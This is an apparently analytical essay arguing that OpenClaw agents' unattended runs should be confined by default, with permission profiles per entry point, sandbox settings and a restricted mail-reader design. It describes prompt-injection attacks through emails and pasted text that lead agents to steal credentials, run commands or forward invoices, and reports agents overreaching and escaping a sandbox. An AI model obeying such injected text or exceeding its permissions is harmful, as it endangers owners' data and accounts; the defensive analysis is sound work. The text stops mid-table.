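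*Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*, by the security company HiddenLayer, argues that a model can't perform access control once untrusted text has entered its context. This holds even when the text is well labeled, because the attacker is trying to mislead the same model that reads the label.

Labels can also be missing or attached to the wrong thing. OpenClaw has settings that disable them for webhooks, Gmail and scheduled jobs, and recommends using these settings only briefly, for debugging. Copied text creates a more ordinary gap, because a label can record that a message came from the group chat, but not which sentences the colleague wrote and which she pasted from the supplier's email.

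## Whether confinement should be the default

Labels on outside text leave a run's access unchanged, so anyone who wants to limit the damage has to limit what the run can reach. Owners can already do that by changing settings. A confined default would do it for them, and they would widen access afterwards where a job needs it. The argument for such a default has five premises:

1. Unattended runs read text that the owner did not write.
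2. That text can still mislead the model.
3. Nobody is present to stop the run.
4. The account's full access exceeds what the task needs.
5. Most owners keep the default settings.

The first four are easy to establish for the 7 a.m. mail summary. Most owners probably do keep the defaults, but the figures cited for this in the press mostly measure something else.

### Outside text, misled models and absent owners

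An inbox is the most obvious source of outside text. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, applies Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" to agents that combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to communicate with outsiders. An email account alone can give an agent all three.

In measurements from 2026, the rate at which such text misleads a model ranges from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 in the public contest that OpenClaw cites to 87.5% for the optimised emails in the second heartbeat study. The rates vary partly because the attackers differed in skill. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports 113 successes in 205 attacks (55%) on QClaw, a variant of OpenClaw. It groups the attacks by intended harm, such as stealing credentials, so the 55% is not a success rate for planted emails.

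None of these figures predicts how an ordinary inbox will affect an ordinary agent, but the argument for confinement by default requires only a rate above zero that nobody can promise to eliminate. Developers already assume this when they design agents. OpenClaw quotes the security policy of its competitor Hermes Agent, under which the operating system is the only security boundary against a hostile model.

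An unattended run has nobody to stop it, but having a person there might add less protection than one would hope. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the permission requests that coding agents make. How closely people examined a request depended on their trust in the agent, time pressure and the possible consequences. The researchers warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a real preference.

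They also summarise an experiment by Yan, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The task required 11 of the 18 actions, and the other seven overreached. A person had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions. Approval prompts therefore protect less than they seem to, even when somebody answers them, so attended runs also benefit from limits that work without anyone's attention. Still, a person who is present can stop a run that is visibly going wrong, as Summer Yue eventually did.

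### More access than the task needs

In the QClaw tests, 85.7% of attempts to get credentials succeeded, for example by reading password files, login keys and environment variables, none of which are needed to summarise mail.

*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) sorts reports of OpenClaw security problems by type of weakness. Access problems were the largest group, at 35.3%. One user who had connected the agent to Discord and Telegram complained that it began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. But the group also includes exposed gateways and weak authentication, which concern who can get in, so agents with too much access account for less than 35.3%.

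### How many owners keep the default

OpenClaw's overview says that people who run the agent for themselves can keep the defaults and don't need to act on the security measures it lists. Owners who follow this advice leave the sandbox and command approvals off. Nobody appears to have published how many do.

For *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used AI coding agents. Of those, 38.2% ran the agent in a sandbox, 10.3% had tried a sandbox and stopped using it, and 51.5% had never used one. Prasakis recruited respondents through his own contacts, a Zurich startup community, and Georgia Tech forums, and he treats the results as anecdotal.

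Settings files give a much larger sample. Claude Code asks before many actions, and users can choose to allow an action permanently. UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 of the files that record these choices from public code repositories. In 22.2% of them, the user had let Claude delete files without asking, and in 14.5% the user had let it run any Python program. Only 1.1% contained a rule forbidding anything.

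The 22.2% is the share of published settings files that let an agent delete files unprompted. The claim that one in five developers allows this is based on that figure, but one developer may have a settings file for each project, and people who publish their settings may not be typical.

Many of these users loosened the default, probably because the prompts interrupted them, and almost nobody tightened it. This is a better argument for a confined default than inertia alone. Hardly anyone will restrict software that starts open, but people given a confined default tend to loosen only parts of it. Even in this sample of people who had granted some permissions, about 78% of the files did not allow unrestricted deletion.

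One of UpGuard's warnings is probably a false alarm. UpGuard treats permission to use `find`, a file-search command that appears in 29.0% of the files, as dangerous because `find` can also launch other programs. Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) initially made the same assumption in *Scanning the Harness*, but they removed 62 findings after reading in Claude Code's documentation that a general permission for `find` doesn't cover launching programs or deleting files.

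Kapner and colleagues found broad permission to run programs in only 2.5% of 2,660 public agent setups, but most had no settings that could contain such a permission. Among the 533 that had such settings, the share was 12.6%, close to UpGuard's figure for Python.

### Where the exposure figures come from

Press reports about OpenClaw's unsafe defaults usually cite the number of gateways reachable from the internet. TechRadar's *How to safely experiment with OpenClaw* gives 17,500, and The Register ran the headline *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*.

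The smaller figure comes from *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), by the security company Hunt.io. The larger one comes from SecurityScorecard's running count, which passed 40,000 in the first 24 hours and kept rising, according to the company's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*. The earliest count in the table is from Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*. Two months later, the blog CyberDesserts repeated the count with Censys data in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026).

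| Exposed gateways | Date in 2026 | Source of the count | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21,639 | 31 January | Censys | Most still asked visitors for a token |
| About 17,500 | Published 3 February | *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* | Identified by the title of the control page |
| 40,214 | Published 9 February | SecurityScorecard | Located at 28,663 internet addresses |
| More than 135,000 | February | SecurityScorecard | A later reading of the running count |
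| 63,070 | 31 March | CyberDesserts | About half on Chinese cloud services |

*ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, repeats a report of more than 500,000 in late March. That is about eight times the Censys figure for the same period, so it needs better support before anyone relies on it.

Some details changed as the press repeated them. TechRadar says the 17,500 installations were found before OpenClaw patched a serious flaw. But *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis* (2026), a community review of the claims, places the fix in version 2026.1.29, and Hunt.io published on 3 February. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that 12,812 installations were open to remote takeover and that 63% were exploitable. Those numbers are inconsistent, because 12,812 is only 32% of the 40,214 installations in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. SecurityScorecard's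 follow-up gives 35.4%.

Even the reliable counts of exposed gateways are weak evidence of whether owners keep the defaults. The gateway normally accepts only local connections, so an exposed one usually belongs to someone who changed that setting or used a container image. Hunt.io looked up 2,500 of the addresses and found 98.6% of them at cloud or hosting companies, so few of these were personal laptops. Nobody knows the total number of installations, so nobody can calculate what share is exposed.

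An owner can also remove a gateway from these counts by closing its port, but as CyberDesserts points out, that does not change the agent's permissions. The laptop in the running example would never have appeared in any of the counts, yet its agent can open the tax folder when it summarizes mail.

One scan result suggests that many people may install the software and then leave it unchanged. According to the community review, 78% of the installations that SecurityScorecard found still showed one of the project's two earlier names, although the project had been renamed OpenClaw by the end of January.

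### Weighing the loss against the cost

The five premises show that an open default is risky, but not that confinement is worth its price. For that, let *p* be the chance that a run goes wrong, *Lfull* the loss if the run has the account's full access, *Lconfined* the loss if it is confined, and *c* the cost of the function that confinement takes away from each run. An unconfined run has an expected loss of *p × Lfull*. A confined run costs *p × Lconfined + c*. Confinement is therefore the better choice when

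*p(Lfull − Lconfined) > c*

A heartbeat every 30 minutes runs 17,520 times a year. Assume that *p* is 1 in 10,000, which nobody has measured. The expected number of failures is then 17,520 ÷ 10,000, or about 1.75 a year. If the runs are also independent of one another, the chance of at least one failure in a year is

*1 − 0.9999¹⁷⁵²⁰ ≈ 83%*

The result depends heavily on the assumed value:

| Assumed *p* per run | Expected failures a year | Chance of at least one |
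|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 17.5 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.75 | 83% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.175 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0175 | 1.7% |

The attack success rates above can't simply replace *p*, because they apply only when a hostile message is present. If one heartbeat in 1,000 reads a hostile email, the agent reads about 17 a year. If the model follows one in ten of them, *p* is 1 in 10,000. If it follows only one in 200, *p* falls to 1 in 200,000, and the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 8%. Ordinary mistakes, such as deleting every email while tidying an inbox, would add to the risk in both cases.

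Real runs aren't independent. A hostile email that stays in the inbox can mislead the agent again at the next heartbeat, so failures would tend to cluster. Clustering would leave the expected number of failures at 1.75 but lower the 83% chance of having at least one. If every incident consisted of ten failed runs, there would be about 0.175 incidents a year and a 16% chance of having any.

To decide whether to confine the heartbeat, the owner has to put a value on the losses. Suppose a failure costs $500 with full access, mostly in time spent replacing stolen keys, and $50 if the run is confined and can only produce a misleading alert. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, confinement saves 4.5 cents per run, or about $790 a year. Confinement is worthwhile if the owner values the abilities it removes at less than that. A heartbeat that only checks mail and the calendar loses very little. If *p* is 1 in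 a million, the saving drops to about $8 a year, and even a small inconvenience outweighs it, unless a failure could destroy something far more valuable, such as the data on the work server.

For a default, *c* also depends on how easily an owner can grant more access. An owner whose job fails for lack of a permission can add it once and then has little further trouble. An owner who never looks at the settings stays protected, whereas under an open default that owner would bear the full loss without having chosen the risk. Uncertainty about *p* therefore favours confinement where permissions are easy to grant.

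### Objections and replies

OpenClaw defends its default mainly on the grounds that the operator is trusted. That is a reasonable basis for letting the operator run any command from the keyboard. But trusting the operator is no reason to trust the people whose mail arrives overnight, and in an unattended run their text can influence what the agent does with the operator's permissions. OpenClaw's defence therefore doesn't weaken the case for confining runs that read outside text.

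A related objection is that the owner wrote the job. The same reply applies to the mail summary, but the objection is much stronger for a fixed command that reads no outside text, such as a nightly backup. No email can redirect it, so *p* is lower. Confinement may also disrupt it more, since a backup needs to read nearly everything it protects. The case for confining such a command by default is therefore weaker than for a run where a model chooses the actions.

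Thoughtworks objects that too much confinement makes an agent useless. It sees "no magic sandbox" that removes the trade-off, because agents that do real work need real data and real services. This objection holds for tasks that need such access. A job that deploys software has to reach the server, so a default that blocks this should be easy to override for that job. But the mail summary doesn't need a shell, so the owner loses nothing by removing it. Confinement can also let an agent do more on its own. Anthropic says that Claude Code's sandbox reduces permission prompts because commands can run freely inside set limits. An unattended job that would otherwise stall on a prompt can then finish.

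Users may also switch off a default that breaks things. In Prasakis's survey, about one in five respondents who had used a sandbox had stopped using it. Respondents complained about sharing files with the sandbox and setting up their tools again inside it. An owner who turns confinement off altogether is no safer than under an open default, and may wrongly believe that some protection remains.

This objection limits what kind of confined default can work. Many owners will run a job without a sandbox if the only alternative is a sandbox that breaks it, so they need a way to give one job access to one folder or tool. Yan's experiment suggests that even this may not be enough, because policies that participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either approving each action or having a model review it. The initial limits therefore have to be sensible without much work from the owner,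 who may grant too much when writing the rules.

Confinement can also fail. Prasakis points to the OpenAI agents that escaped a sandbox through a chain of vulnerabilities and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The risk of escape raises *Lconfined*, because some confined runs will still cause the full loss. This reduces the benefit of a sandbox but doesn't remove it. The risk matters most for highly capable agents that have many attempts.

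The objection that most limits the conclusion is that a sandbox does not stop misuse of an email account the agent legitimately holds. If a hostile message persuades the agent to forward invoices through that account, the loss is the same inside a container as outside it. *Lfull − Lconfined* is then zero for that harm, and if that were the only harm at stake, a sandbox would not justify even a small burden. Thoughtworks recommends restricting which internet addresses an agent can contact, but a job that sends mail must be able to reach the mail service.

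A confined default therefore has to cover accounts and tools as well as files and commands. The 7 a.m. summary doesn't need permission to send mail, but a job that answers customers does, because it has to read strangers' messages and reply to them. Confinement would keep that job away from the tax folder and the server keys, but a misled model could still send a customer anything it had read in the mailbox.

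## How to set permissions by entry point

The mail summary, the heartbeat and the group chat need different permissions, so one restricted setting for all of them would be too strict for some runs and too loose for others. The gateway can instead set limits as each run starts, based on what triggered it and before the model reads any text that could influence the choice.

### The selection procedure

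The gateway first records the run's source, which is what triggered the run and whose text it will read. For example, "timer, owner's text only" and "timer, incoming mail" are different sources. Each source has a profile that lists what its runs can reach.

```
start_run(source, task, parent):
    sources = {source}              # written by the gateway, not the model
    limits  = PROFILE[source], or NO_ACCESS if it has no profile

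    if task has a tool list:
        limits.tools = limits.tools ∩ task.tools

    if parent exists:               # another run started or scheduled this one
        sources = sources ∪ parent.sources
        limits  = limits ∩ parent.limits

    credentials = those in limits.credentials that limits.tools need
    run the model with limits and credentials

    for each tool call:
        refuse it unless limits allow it
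    for each new sub-agent, stored job or message to another session:
        store sources and limits with it
```

Suppose the profile for incoming mail allows the mail reader and the calendar reader, and the summary job's own list includes the mail reader and the messaging tool. The run gets only the mail reader, because no other tool is on both lists. The gateway then attaches only the mailbox login.

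No text the model reads can widen the limits, even if the owner typed it, because the gateway can't determine whether a tool call follows the owner's instructions or a stranger's. To let a job do more, the owner changes its profile on an authenticated settings page, and the change applies from the next run. The gateway can safely narrow the limits during a run, for example by withdrawing the shell from an attended run once the model opens a web page.

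OpenClaw spreads these steps over several settings, such as the tool list stored with a job and the sandbox settings of each agent. Some of these settings follow the rule against widening. According to OpenClaw's *Modes, scope, and backend*, an administrator can exempt a chat from the sandbox only while the chat is idle, and the gateway never changes the sandbox while a turn is running. Owners can also give a class of users a role that requires a sandbox. Sessions those users create then stay in the sandbox regardless of the agent's setting, and commands fail if the sandbox is unavailable.

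### Passing the label on

An agent can delegate part of its work to a sub-agent, a second run with its own instructions. If the sub-agent started without a record of where the request came from, a misled run could get around its limits by delegating. A run could do the same by storing a job if the gateway recorded only "timer" as the job's source and not the group chat where it originated.

Messages between sessions are easier to overlook. Suppose the gateway confines the group chat to a sandbox but leaves the main session on the host. If the group session has a tool for messaging other sessions, it can pass a request to the main session, which handles it on the host without the group's limits unless the gateway applies them to that turn.

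The gateway has to save the label with each stored job, because the conversation that created the job may have ended by the time it runs. OpenClaw does not pass that conversation's request state to scheduled runs, so the limits have to be stored in the job itself, as its tool list is. A run started by hand keeps the authority of the person who started it, so an owner who tests the 7 a.m. job by clicking a button may be testing it with different rights from those of the scheduled run. Scheduling a trial for two minutes later is a better check.

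This rule has a drawback. If every turn inherited the label of everything in its history, the owner's main conversation would soon pick up the "strangers' mail" label from a heartbeat and lose shell access. The owner would then switch the rule off. The practical solution is to read outside content in separate sessions, so that the label rarely reaches the conversation where the owner needs full access.

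### OpenClaw's three sandbox modes

OpenClaw's sandbox mode is the closest it has to a single setting for entry points. With `off`, the default, tools run on the host. With `all`, every session runs in a sandbox. With `non-main`, every session runs in a sandbox except the agent's main one, which OpenClaw identifies by its session key.

| Entry point | Session key | `off` | `non-main` | `all` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
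| Owner's chat | `agent:<agentId>:main` | Host | Host | Sandbox |
| Direct message from an approved sender | By default, the main session's key | Host | Host | Sandbox |
| Group message | The group's own key | Host | Sandbox | Sandbox |
| Heartbeat ("Proactive check") | The main session's key | Host | Host | Sandbox |
| Isolated job | A key containing `cron:<jobId>` | Host | Sandbox | Sandbox |
| System event | The main session's key | Host | Host | Sandbox |
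| Command job | The key has no effect on where it runs | Host | Host | Host |

The table applies when the gateway runs directly on the laptop, no role requires a sandbox and nobody has exempted a chat. "Sandbox" means that shell commands and file tools run in a sandbox, while the gateway stays on the host.

A system event doesn't start its own run, so its row shows where the model's next turn in the main session would run commands. Command jobs bypass the agent, so `all` doesn't cover them, and an owner who wants to confine a backup script has to use the operating system.

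The `non-main` column has a gap, because the mode confines requests from a known colleague but leaves unsolicited email with the owner's full access. Suppose a colleague pastes a supplier's email into the group chat, and the email misleads the model into running a command. The group has its own key, so the command runs in a container that doesn't hold the tax folder. The same email also arrives in the owner's inbox, where the heartbeat reads it. The heartbeat uses the main session's key, so the command runs on the host and can open the folder.

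This happens because a session key records which conversation a run belongs to, but `non-main` uses it as a substitute for who wrote the text. That works for groups but fails when outside text enters the main conversation, including through direct messages from approved colleagues and webhook notices that wake the main session. The label "job" isn't a reliable guide either, because the jobs that OpenClaw made from old heartbeat tasks still use the main session.

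OpenClaw's `non-main` setting lets an owner keep working on the host while other conversations run elsewhere. To keep heartbeats and direct messages off the host as well, the owner can move the heartbeat to an isolated session and give each direct-message sender a separate one. Switching to `all` also does this, but it takes the owner's own chat off the host too.

A separate setting, `scope`, determines how many containers there are. The default is one per agent, so under `non-main` the group chat and the isolated 7 a.m. job share a container if they use the same agent. If the agent is misled in the group chat and leaves a file in the shared workspace, that file could still be there when the morning job runs. Setting `scope` to `session` gives each session its own container.

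### What a profile has to specify

**Files.** OpenClaw offers three levels of access to the agent's workspace, the folder that holds its instructions and working files. With `none`, the default, tools use a separate sandbox folder instead. With `ro`, they can read the workspace but not change it. With `rw`, they can do both. Both `none` and `ro` keep a misled agent from writing to the memory files in the workspace. These levels don't apply to other folders that the owner mounts in the container.

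**Network.** A program inside a container with no network connection can't upload files, but the profile still has to remove tools that work through the gateway, such as the one that sends chat messages. Anthropic says of its own sandboxes that any route out to the network can leak whatever the agent can read.

A list of permitted tools is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it blocks new plugins by default. In OpenClaw, a denial overrides a permission. OpenClaw advises owners who want a read-only agent to deny both the shell and the tools that edit files.

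**Credentials.** Commands in OpenClaw's sandbox do not inherit the gateway's environment variables, so the owner has to supply any key a job needs. Any program in the container can then read that key. Keeping the key outside the sandbox is safer. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, a proxy (a program that relays requests) holds the user's GitHub token outside the sandbox and issues limited credentials for use inside. OpenClaw's cloud workers, which run coding sessions on temporary machines, get credentials that expire after ten minutes, so a stolen one soon stops working.

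**Identity.** An agent that logs in as the owner has all the owner's rights at that service, and the service's records don't show which of them acted. If the agent has its own account, the owner can share one calendar with it, see what it did and revoke its access without changing their own password. Red Hat (2026) applies this idea when it runs OpenClaw on its hosted developer platform. Each user has one project for their own work and a strictly separated one for the agent's gateway and credential proxy, and the agent can access only the work project. Red Hat adopted this design because the platform's existing container restrictions didn't address access to credentials or network boundaries. A separate account still needs narrow rights, because an agent with full access to the owner's mailbox can forward the owner's invoices even if its actions are easier to audit.

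### The container's defaults

Once the owner turns on the sandbox, OpenClaw defaults to Docker, a widely used program for running containers. The container's default settings are restrictive.

| Part of the container | OpenClaw's default | Effect on a misled command |
|---|---|---|
| Network | None | It can't upload files or download programs |
| System files | Read-only | It can't replace installed programs |
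| Linux capabilities (special administrative powers) | All removed | It can't, for example, reconfigure the network |
| User | Not the administrator | It can't do things reserved for the administrator |
| Gaining privileges | Blocked | It can't acquire more rights by starting another program |
| Agent's workspace | Not mounted | It can't change the agent's instructions |

Commands can still write to temporary folders and to the sandbox's own workspace. OpenClaw also publishes a sample configuration that limits a container to 256 processes and one gigabyte of memory. Those are example values, so an owner who wants these limits should set them explicitly.

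OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* says the sandbox is "not a perfect security boundary". Containers share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. The owner can also accidentally undo the protection by mounting Docker's control file in the container, which effectively gives the container control of the host. OpenClaw's stricter defaults break jobs that need software the basic image lacks.

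### The elevated route out

Some commands have to run on the host, such as those that install software on the laptop. OpenClaw rejects ordinary commands that try to run outside an active sandbox, but provides an exception called elevated mode. This mode affects only `exec` and can't restore a tool that the tool policy denies.

According to OpenClaw's *Elevated mode*, `/elevated on` sends a session's commands to the host and keeps the approval rules, while `/elevated full` can also skip approvals if the host's policy is already permissive. `/elevated off` returns the session to the sandbox. The owner has to enable the feature and list the senders who may use it on each chat service. Sessions whose role requires a sandbox can't use it.

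Keeping the approval rules provides little protection in a default installation, where approvals are off. The larger weakness is that elevated mode checks who sent the message, but a trusted sender can ask the agent to read an untrusted email. The model can also request elevation for a single command. If the owner asks for a summary of the inbox, a hostile message in it could lead the model to run a command outside the sandbox under the owner's permission.

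Shared sessions add another risk. An owner might turn on elevated mode to install a printer driver and forget to turn it off before a heartbeat runs in the same session. The sender check might stop the heartbeat from using the host, but the sandbox escape that OpenClaw fixed in version 2026.3.31 also involved context inherited through a heartbeat. Agents that handle unattended work have no good use for elevated mode, so the owner should disable it for them.

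### Checks on tool calls come too early

The procedure checks tool calls against a run's limits only before the tool runs. If the model calls `exec` with `python report.py`, the gateway receives the script's name but not a list of what the script will do. Once the script starts, it opens files and contacts websites through the operating system rather than through tool calls, so neither the tool policy nor an approval prompt applies to those actions. Reading the script first would help only a little, because it can load other code or behave differently depending on the date.

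Only a layer beneath a program, such as the operating system, can limit it while it runs. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes how Claude Code does this for shell commands. The user defines which files and internet addresses commands can reach, and the operating system enforces those limits on each command and every process it starts. A script that tries to open a forbidden folder gets an error, whatever prompted the attempt.

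Anthropic says that sandbox still isn't enough for an unattended run because it covers only shell commands. Claude Code's built-in file tools run directly on the host, as do hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points) and MCP servers (separate programs that supply an agent with extra tools). Suppose text on a hostile web page leads Claude to try to add a line to a file that the computer runs at login. If the file is outside the sandbox's boundary, the sandbox would stop a shell command from writing the line, but it wouldn't stop Claude's file-editing tool.

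A person answering prompts could catch that edit. If the user turns off all prompts, Anthropic tells them to run the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or its sandbox runtime, so that one boundary covers the whole session. If a classifier reviews actions instead, Anthropic recommends such a boundary but doesn't require it. In both cases, it says the command-only sandbox is insufficient for fully unattended runs.

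Even a sandbox around the whole process can fail to contain changes that take effect after the run ends. Claude Code needs to write to its own configuration folder, and a misled agent could save a hook there that runs outside the sandbox the next time the user starts the program. Anthropic therefore advises users to block writes to the sensitive parts of that folder and, after an unattended run, to review whatever was left writable.

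OpenClaw's sandbox covers its file tools as well as its shell, unlike Claude Code's, which covers only commands. OpenClaw's gateway and its plugins run outside the sandbox.

### A reader with almost no tools

A job that reads strangers' email rarely needs access to much else. The email can go to a restricted reader, which is an agent that receives untrusted text, has almost no tools and passes on a limited result. If an email misleads this agent, it has few tools to misuse.

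OpenClaw publishes a complete configuration for Gmail. A small program outside the model holds the Gmail login and forwards each new email to the gateway. The gateway starts a fresh run of an agent called `mail_reader` and puts the sender, subject and text into its prompt, with an instruction to summarise them as untrusted data. `mail_reader` therefore needs no mailbox login or tool for fetching mail.

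The email reader has one tool, which reports the status of its own session and is there because OpenClaw aborts a run that has no tools. The configuration denies the shell, file tools, web access, the browser and scheduling. Each email gets its own session and sandbox, so a misled reader can disclose only the attacker's own message and can't alter the summary of any other email.

By default, OpenClaw lets agents contact one another. This works against the design because a reader agent with a messaging tool could send a stranger's instructions to the main agent. The narrow tool list excludes such tools, but an owner who later adds one should also restrict which agents the reader can contact.

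The form of the reader's result determines what still gets through. A prose summary can carry a false statement, such as a supplier's "new" bank details, or an instruction. If the reader writes "the sender asks the assistant to forward the last ten invoices", an agent with a mail tool might do so. The second agent has the same weakness as the first, and the text now seems to come from another agent in the same system.

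Fixed fields are much safer. Suppose the reader may return only one of four categories and whether the email needs a reply today. That gives

*4 × 2 = 8 possible results*

or three bits of information. A sender can still choose among the eight, for instance by making junk look urgent, but can't fit an instruction into them. The limit holds only if ordinary code rejects every other answer, since a misled model may ignore a request to fill in a form. OpenClaw's sample configuration produces prose and includes no such check.

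It is sensible to send prose to people and fixed fields to agents that have tools. A morning summary limited to eight possible codes would be little use to the owner, who can read prose without running its instructions as commands. The owner can still believe a well-written lie about bank details. OpenClaw can send the reader agent's summary straight to a chosen chat, so no second agent has to read it.

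OpenClaw suggests testing the reader with an email, sent from another account, that tells it to follow a link and run a command. The owner should then look at the full record of the run, because a harmless summary doesn't prove that the model tried nothing else. Any attempt to open the link, write a file or run a command counts as a failed test.

### Profiles for the laptop

The laptop needs two agents besides the owner's. A mail agent handles the 7 a.m. summary and the heartbeat, and a project agent handles the group chat. Both run in sandbox mode `all`, with one container per session and no elevated mode.

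| | 7 a.m. mail summary | Heartbeat | Group chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Timer; strangers' mail | Timer; strangers' mail and invitations | Two colleagues and whatever they paste |
| Session | Isolated job | Isolated job | The group's own session |
| Files | `none` | `none` | `ro`, with copies of the project documents |
| Container's network | None | None | None |
| Tools | Read mail | Read mail; read calendar | Read files; read and add events in the project calendar |
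| Credentials | Read-only access to the inbox | Read-only access to the inbox and calendar | Access to the project calendar only |
| Identity | The agent's own account, which the owner has let read the inbox | The same account, which can also read the calendar | A second account, which is also the agent's name in the chat |
| Output | The scheduler messages the owner | The scheduler messages the owner, or stays silent | A reply in the same group |

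This works only if reading mail is a separate tool. An MCP mail server can offer reading and sending as separate tools, so the owner can allow only reading. With a command-line mail program, the job would need shell access, so protection would have to come from the read-only login and the container instead of the tool list. In either case, the login belongs with the mail tool, outside the container.

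The summary job reads the whole night's mail in one run, so a hostile email could cause the model to leave out a real one. The owner can avoid this by having the restricted reader handle each message separately, but this requires more runs and produces more notifications. The single run is probably good enough for someone who will open the inbox later that morning anyway.

To set up the heartbeat, the owner deletes the default Proactive check, which OpenClaw won't recreate, and creates an isolated job with the same two-line checklist. The job has no access to the scheduling tool, which OpenClaw also uses to edit a job's private note, so a hostile email can't leave an instruction for the next check. Because of this restriction, the owner will occasionally get a repeated alert or a reminder for a cancelled meeting.

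The project agent's workspace should contain only copies of documents that both colleagues may see, because they can ask for anything in it and the model can't be reliably instructed to withhold a file. The copies will go out of date unless the owner refreshes them. When a colleague pastes in the supplier's email, the most harm it can do to the calendar is to add wrong dates, which all three people can see. The tax folder and the keys to the work server aren't in the container, and the agent has no tool for messaging anyone outside the group.

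The owner's own chat can stay on the host with shell access, as long as nothing else uses that session. The colleagues' direct messages would use it, so the owner should turn them off or send them to the project agent. Web pages that the owner asks about still bring in outside text, but those runs start with someone at the keyboard.

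## What a confined default requires of the deployment

The laptop's mail agent can run in a sandbox only if the laptop has one. An ordinary OpenClaw installation doesn't need container software, because it runs commands directly on the host. With a confined default, the installer would have to set up a working sandbox on every machine, or leave timers and channels off on any machine where it couldn't.

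OpenClaw's default sandbox depends on six things, including an image, which is a package of files and programs that Docker uses to start containers.

| Requirement | Purpose | What OpenClaw provides |
|---|---|---|
| A container runtime, or similar support in the operating system | Enforces the limits | Nothing; the owner installs Docker or Podman |
| An image | Supplies the programs that commands need | Instructions for building one |
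| Permission to start containers | Lets the gateway create the sandbox | Nothing; it depends on the gateway's account |
| A working folder | Holds the run's files | A new folder inside OpenClaw's own folder |
| Network rules | Set which addresses the run can reach | No network |
| Credentials | Let the run log in to services | None; the owner supplies each one |

All six must still work when the job runs at 7 a.m. If the owner quits Docker the evening before to free memory, the job has no sandbox.

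### The inbox job after confinement

Suppose the owner created the mail summary before thinking about confinement. Each morning the agent runs a small Node program that logs in to the mail server with a password from an environment variable. The program uses a list in the documents folder to mark messages from clients as urgent. The owner now sets the sandbox mode to `all` and changes nothing else.

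On the first morning, the job stops because the container image is missing. OpenClaw prints an instruction to build it. It doesn't fall back on a standard Debian image, because its file-editing tools need Python inside the container. Building the image takes one command, but the script for it comes only with OpenClaw's source code, so people who installed the packaged version have to paste a longer command from the documentation.

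The default container image doesn't include Node. An owner might install it with `setupCommand`, which OpenClaw runs once when it creates a container. Installation needs a network connection, writable system files and administrator rights inside the container, all of which the default settings remove. If the owner restores them, they remain in force when the agent later reads mail. The sample configuration in OpenSkyNet's *Docker*, a spring 2026 copy of OpenClaw's guide, includes an installation command but enables none of the three, so by the guide's own notes the command would fail. Installing Node while building the image is safer because the finished container then needs no extra rights.

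The next failure is a login error, because the container doesn't inherit the password from the gateway's environment. The owner can add the password to the sandbox's own settings, but OpenClaw warns that anyone who can control Docker can display it. Mounting a secret file in the container avoids that exposure, though commands run in the container can still read the password.

Even with the password, the program can't reach the mail server because the container has no network access. Connecting the container to an ordinary Docker network fixes this but also lets a command from a misled agent upload files to any website. OpenClaw's network setting selects a Docker network but doesn't specify permitted addresses, so an owner who wants to allow only the mail server has to add a firewall or proxy.

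Some mail services require a helper program on the laptop, which other programs contact at 127.0.0.1. Inside a container, that address refers to the container. OpenClaw's *Docker* gives a hostname for reaching services on the host and notes that the service must listen on an address Docker can reach. In its examples, local AI model servers listen on every address, which may also open them to other devices on the home network.

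The client list is the last thing missing. Mounting the documents folder would make the list available, but it would also expose the tax folder. The owner can instead copy the list to a separate folder and mount that read-only. OpenClaw won't mount `~/.config`, so if the mail program keeps its settings there, the owner has to supply the ones it needs some other way.

The table marks what each repair gives back to a run that a hostile email has misled.

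| Repair | Access restored |
|---|---|
| Build the default image, or one that includes Node | None |
| Install Node inside the container | Internet access and administrator rights inside the container |
| Put the mail password in the sandbox settings | Everything the password allows in the mailbox |
| Connect the container to an ordinary network | Uploads to any website |
| Mount the documents folder | The tax folder |
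| Mount a copy of the client list, read-only | The client list |
| Read mail through a separate tool outside the container | The mail that the tool returns |

An owner who picks the quickest repair each time ends up with a sandboxed job that can read the tax folder, log in to the mailbox and upload to any website. The separate mail tool fixes both the password and network failures, because it holds the login and makes the connection itself. The owner may also have to permit the tool for sandboxed sessions. In OpenSkyNet's copy, the default tool list for those sessions covers the shell, files and other sessions, but not mail.

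### When the sandbox is unavailable

A system fails closed if it refuses to run when a protection is missing, and fails open if it runs anyway. If the 7 a.m. job fails closed, no summary arrives and the owner soon notices. If it fails open, the owner receives an ordinary summary and may not realize that the job ran with full access.

For a single run, OpenClaw mostly fails closed. The run stops if the default image is missing, or if a sandbox was explicitly requested and no runtime exists. A run can also require its sub-agents to be sandboxed, and OpenClaw then refuses to start any that aren't. These checks don't help if the sandbox mode is `off`.

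The setup script for running the whole gateway in Docker can switch the mode to `off` even when the owner has requested sandboxing with `OPENCLAW_SANDBOX=1`. According to OpenSkyNet's copy of the guide, the script resets the mode if it can't complete the sandbox setup, so that a broken setting doesn't persist. OpenClaw's own guide still described the reset in May 2026, but without the reason.

The reason makes sense, since a gateway with the sandbox on and no access to Docker can't run any confined command. But those commands would have failed closed. After the reset, they succeed without a sandbox.

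The guide doesn't describe what the owner sees on the screen. The script's March 2026 code, in OpenClaw's *feat(docker): add opt-in sandbox support for Docker deployments*, handles four problems differently:

| Problem | Message | Resulting mode |
|---|---|---|
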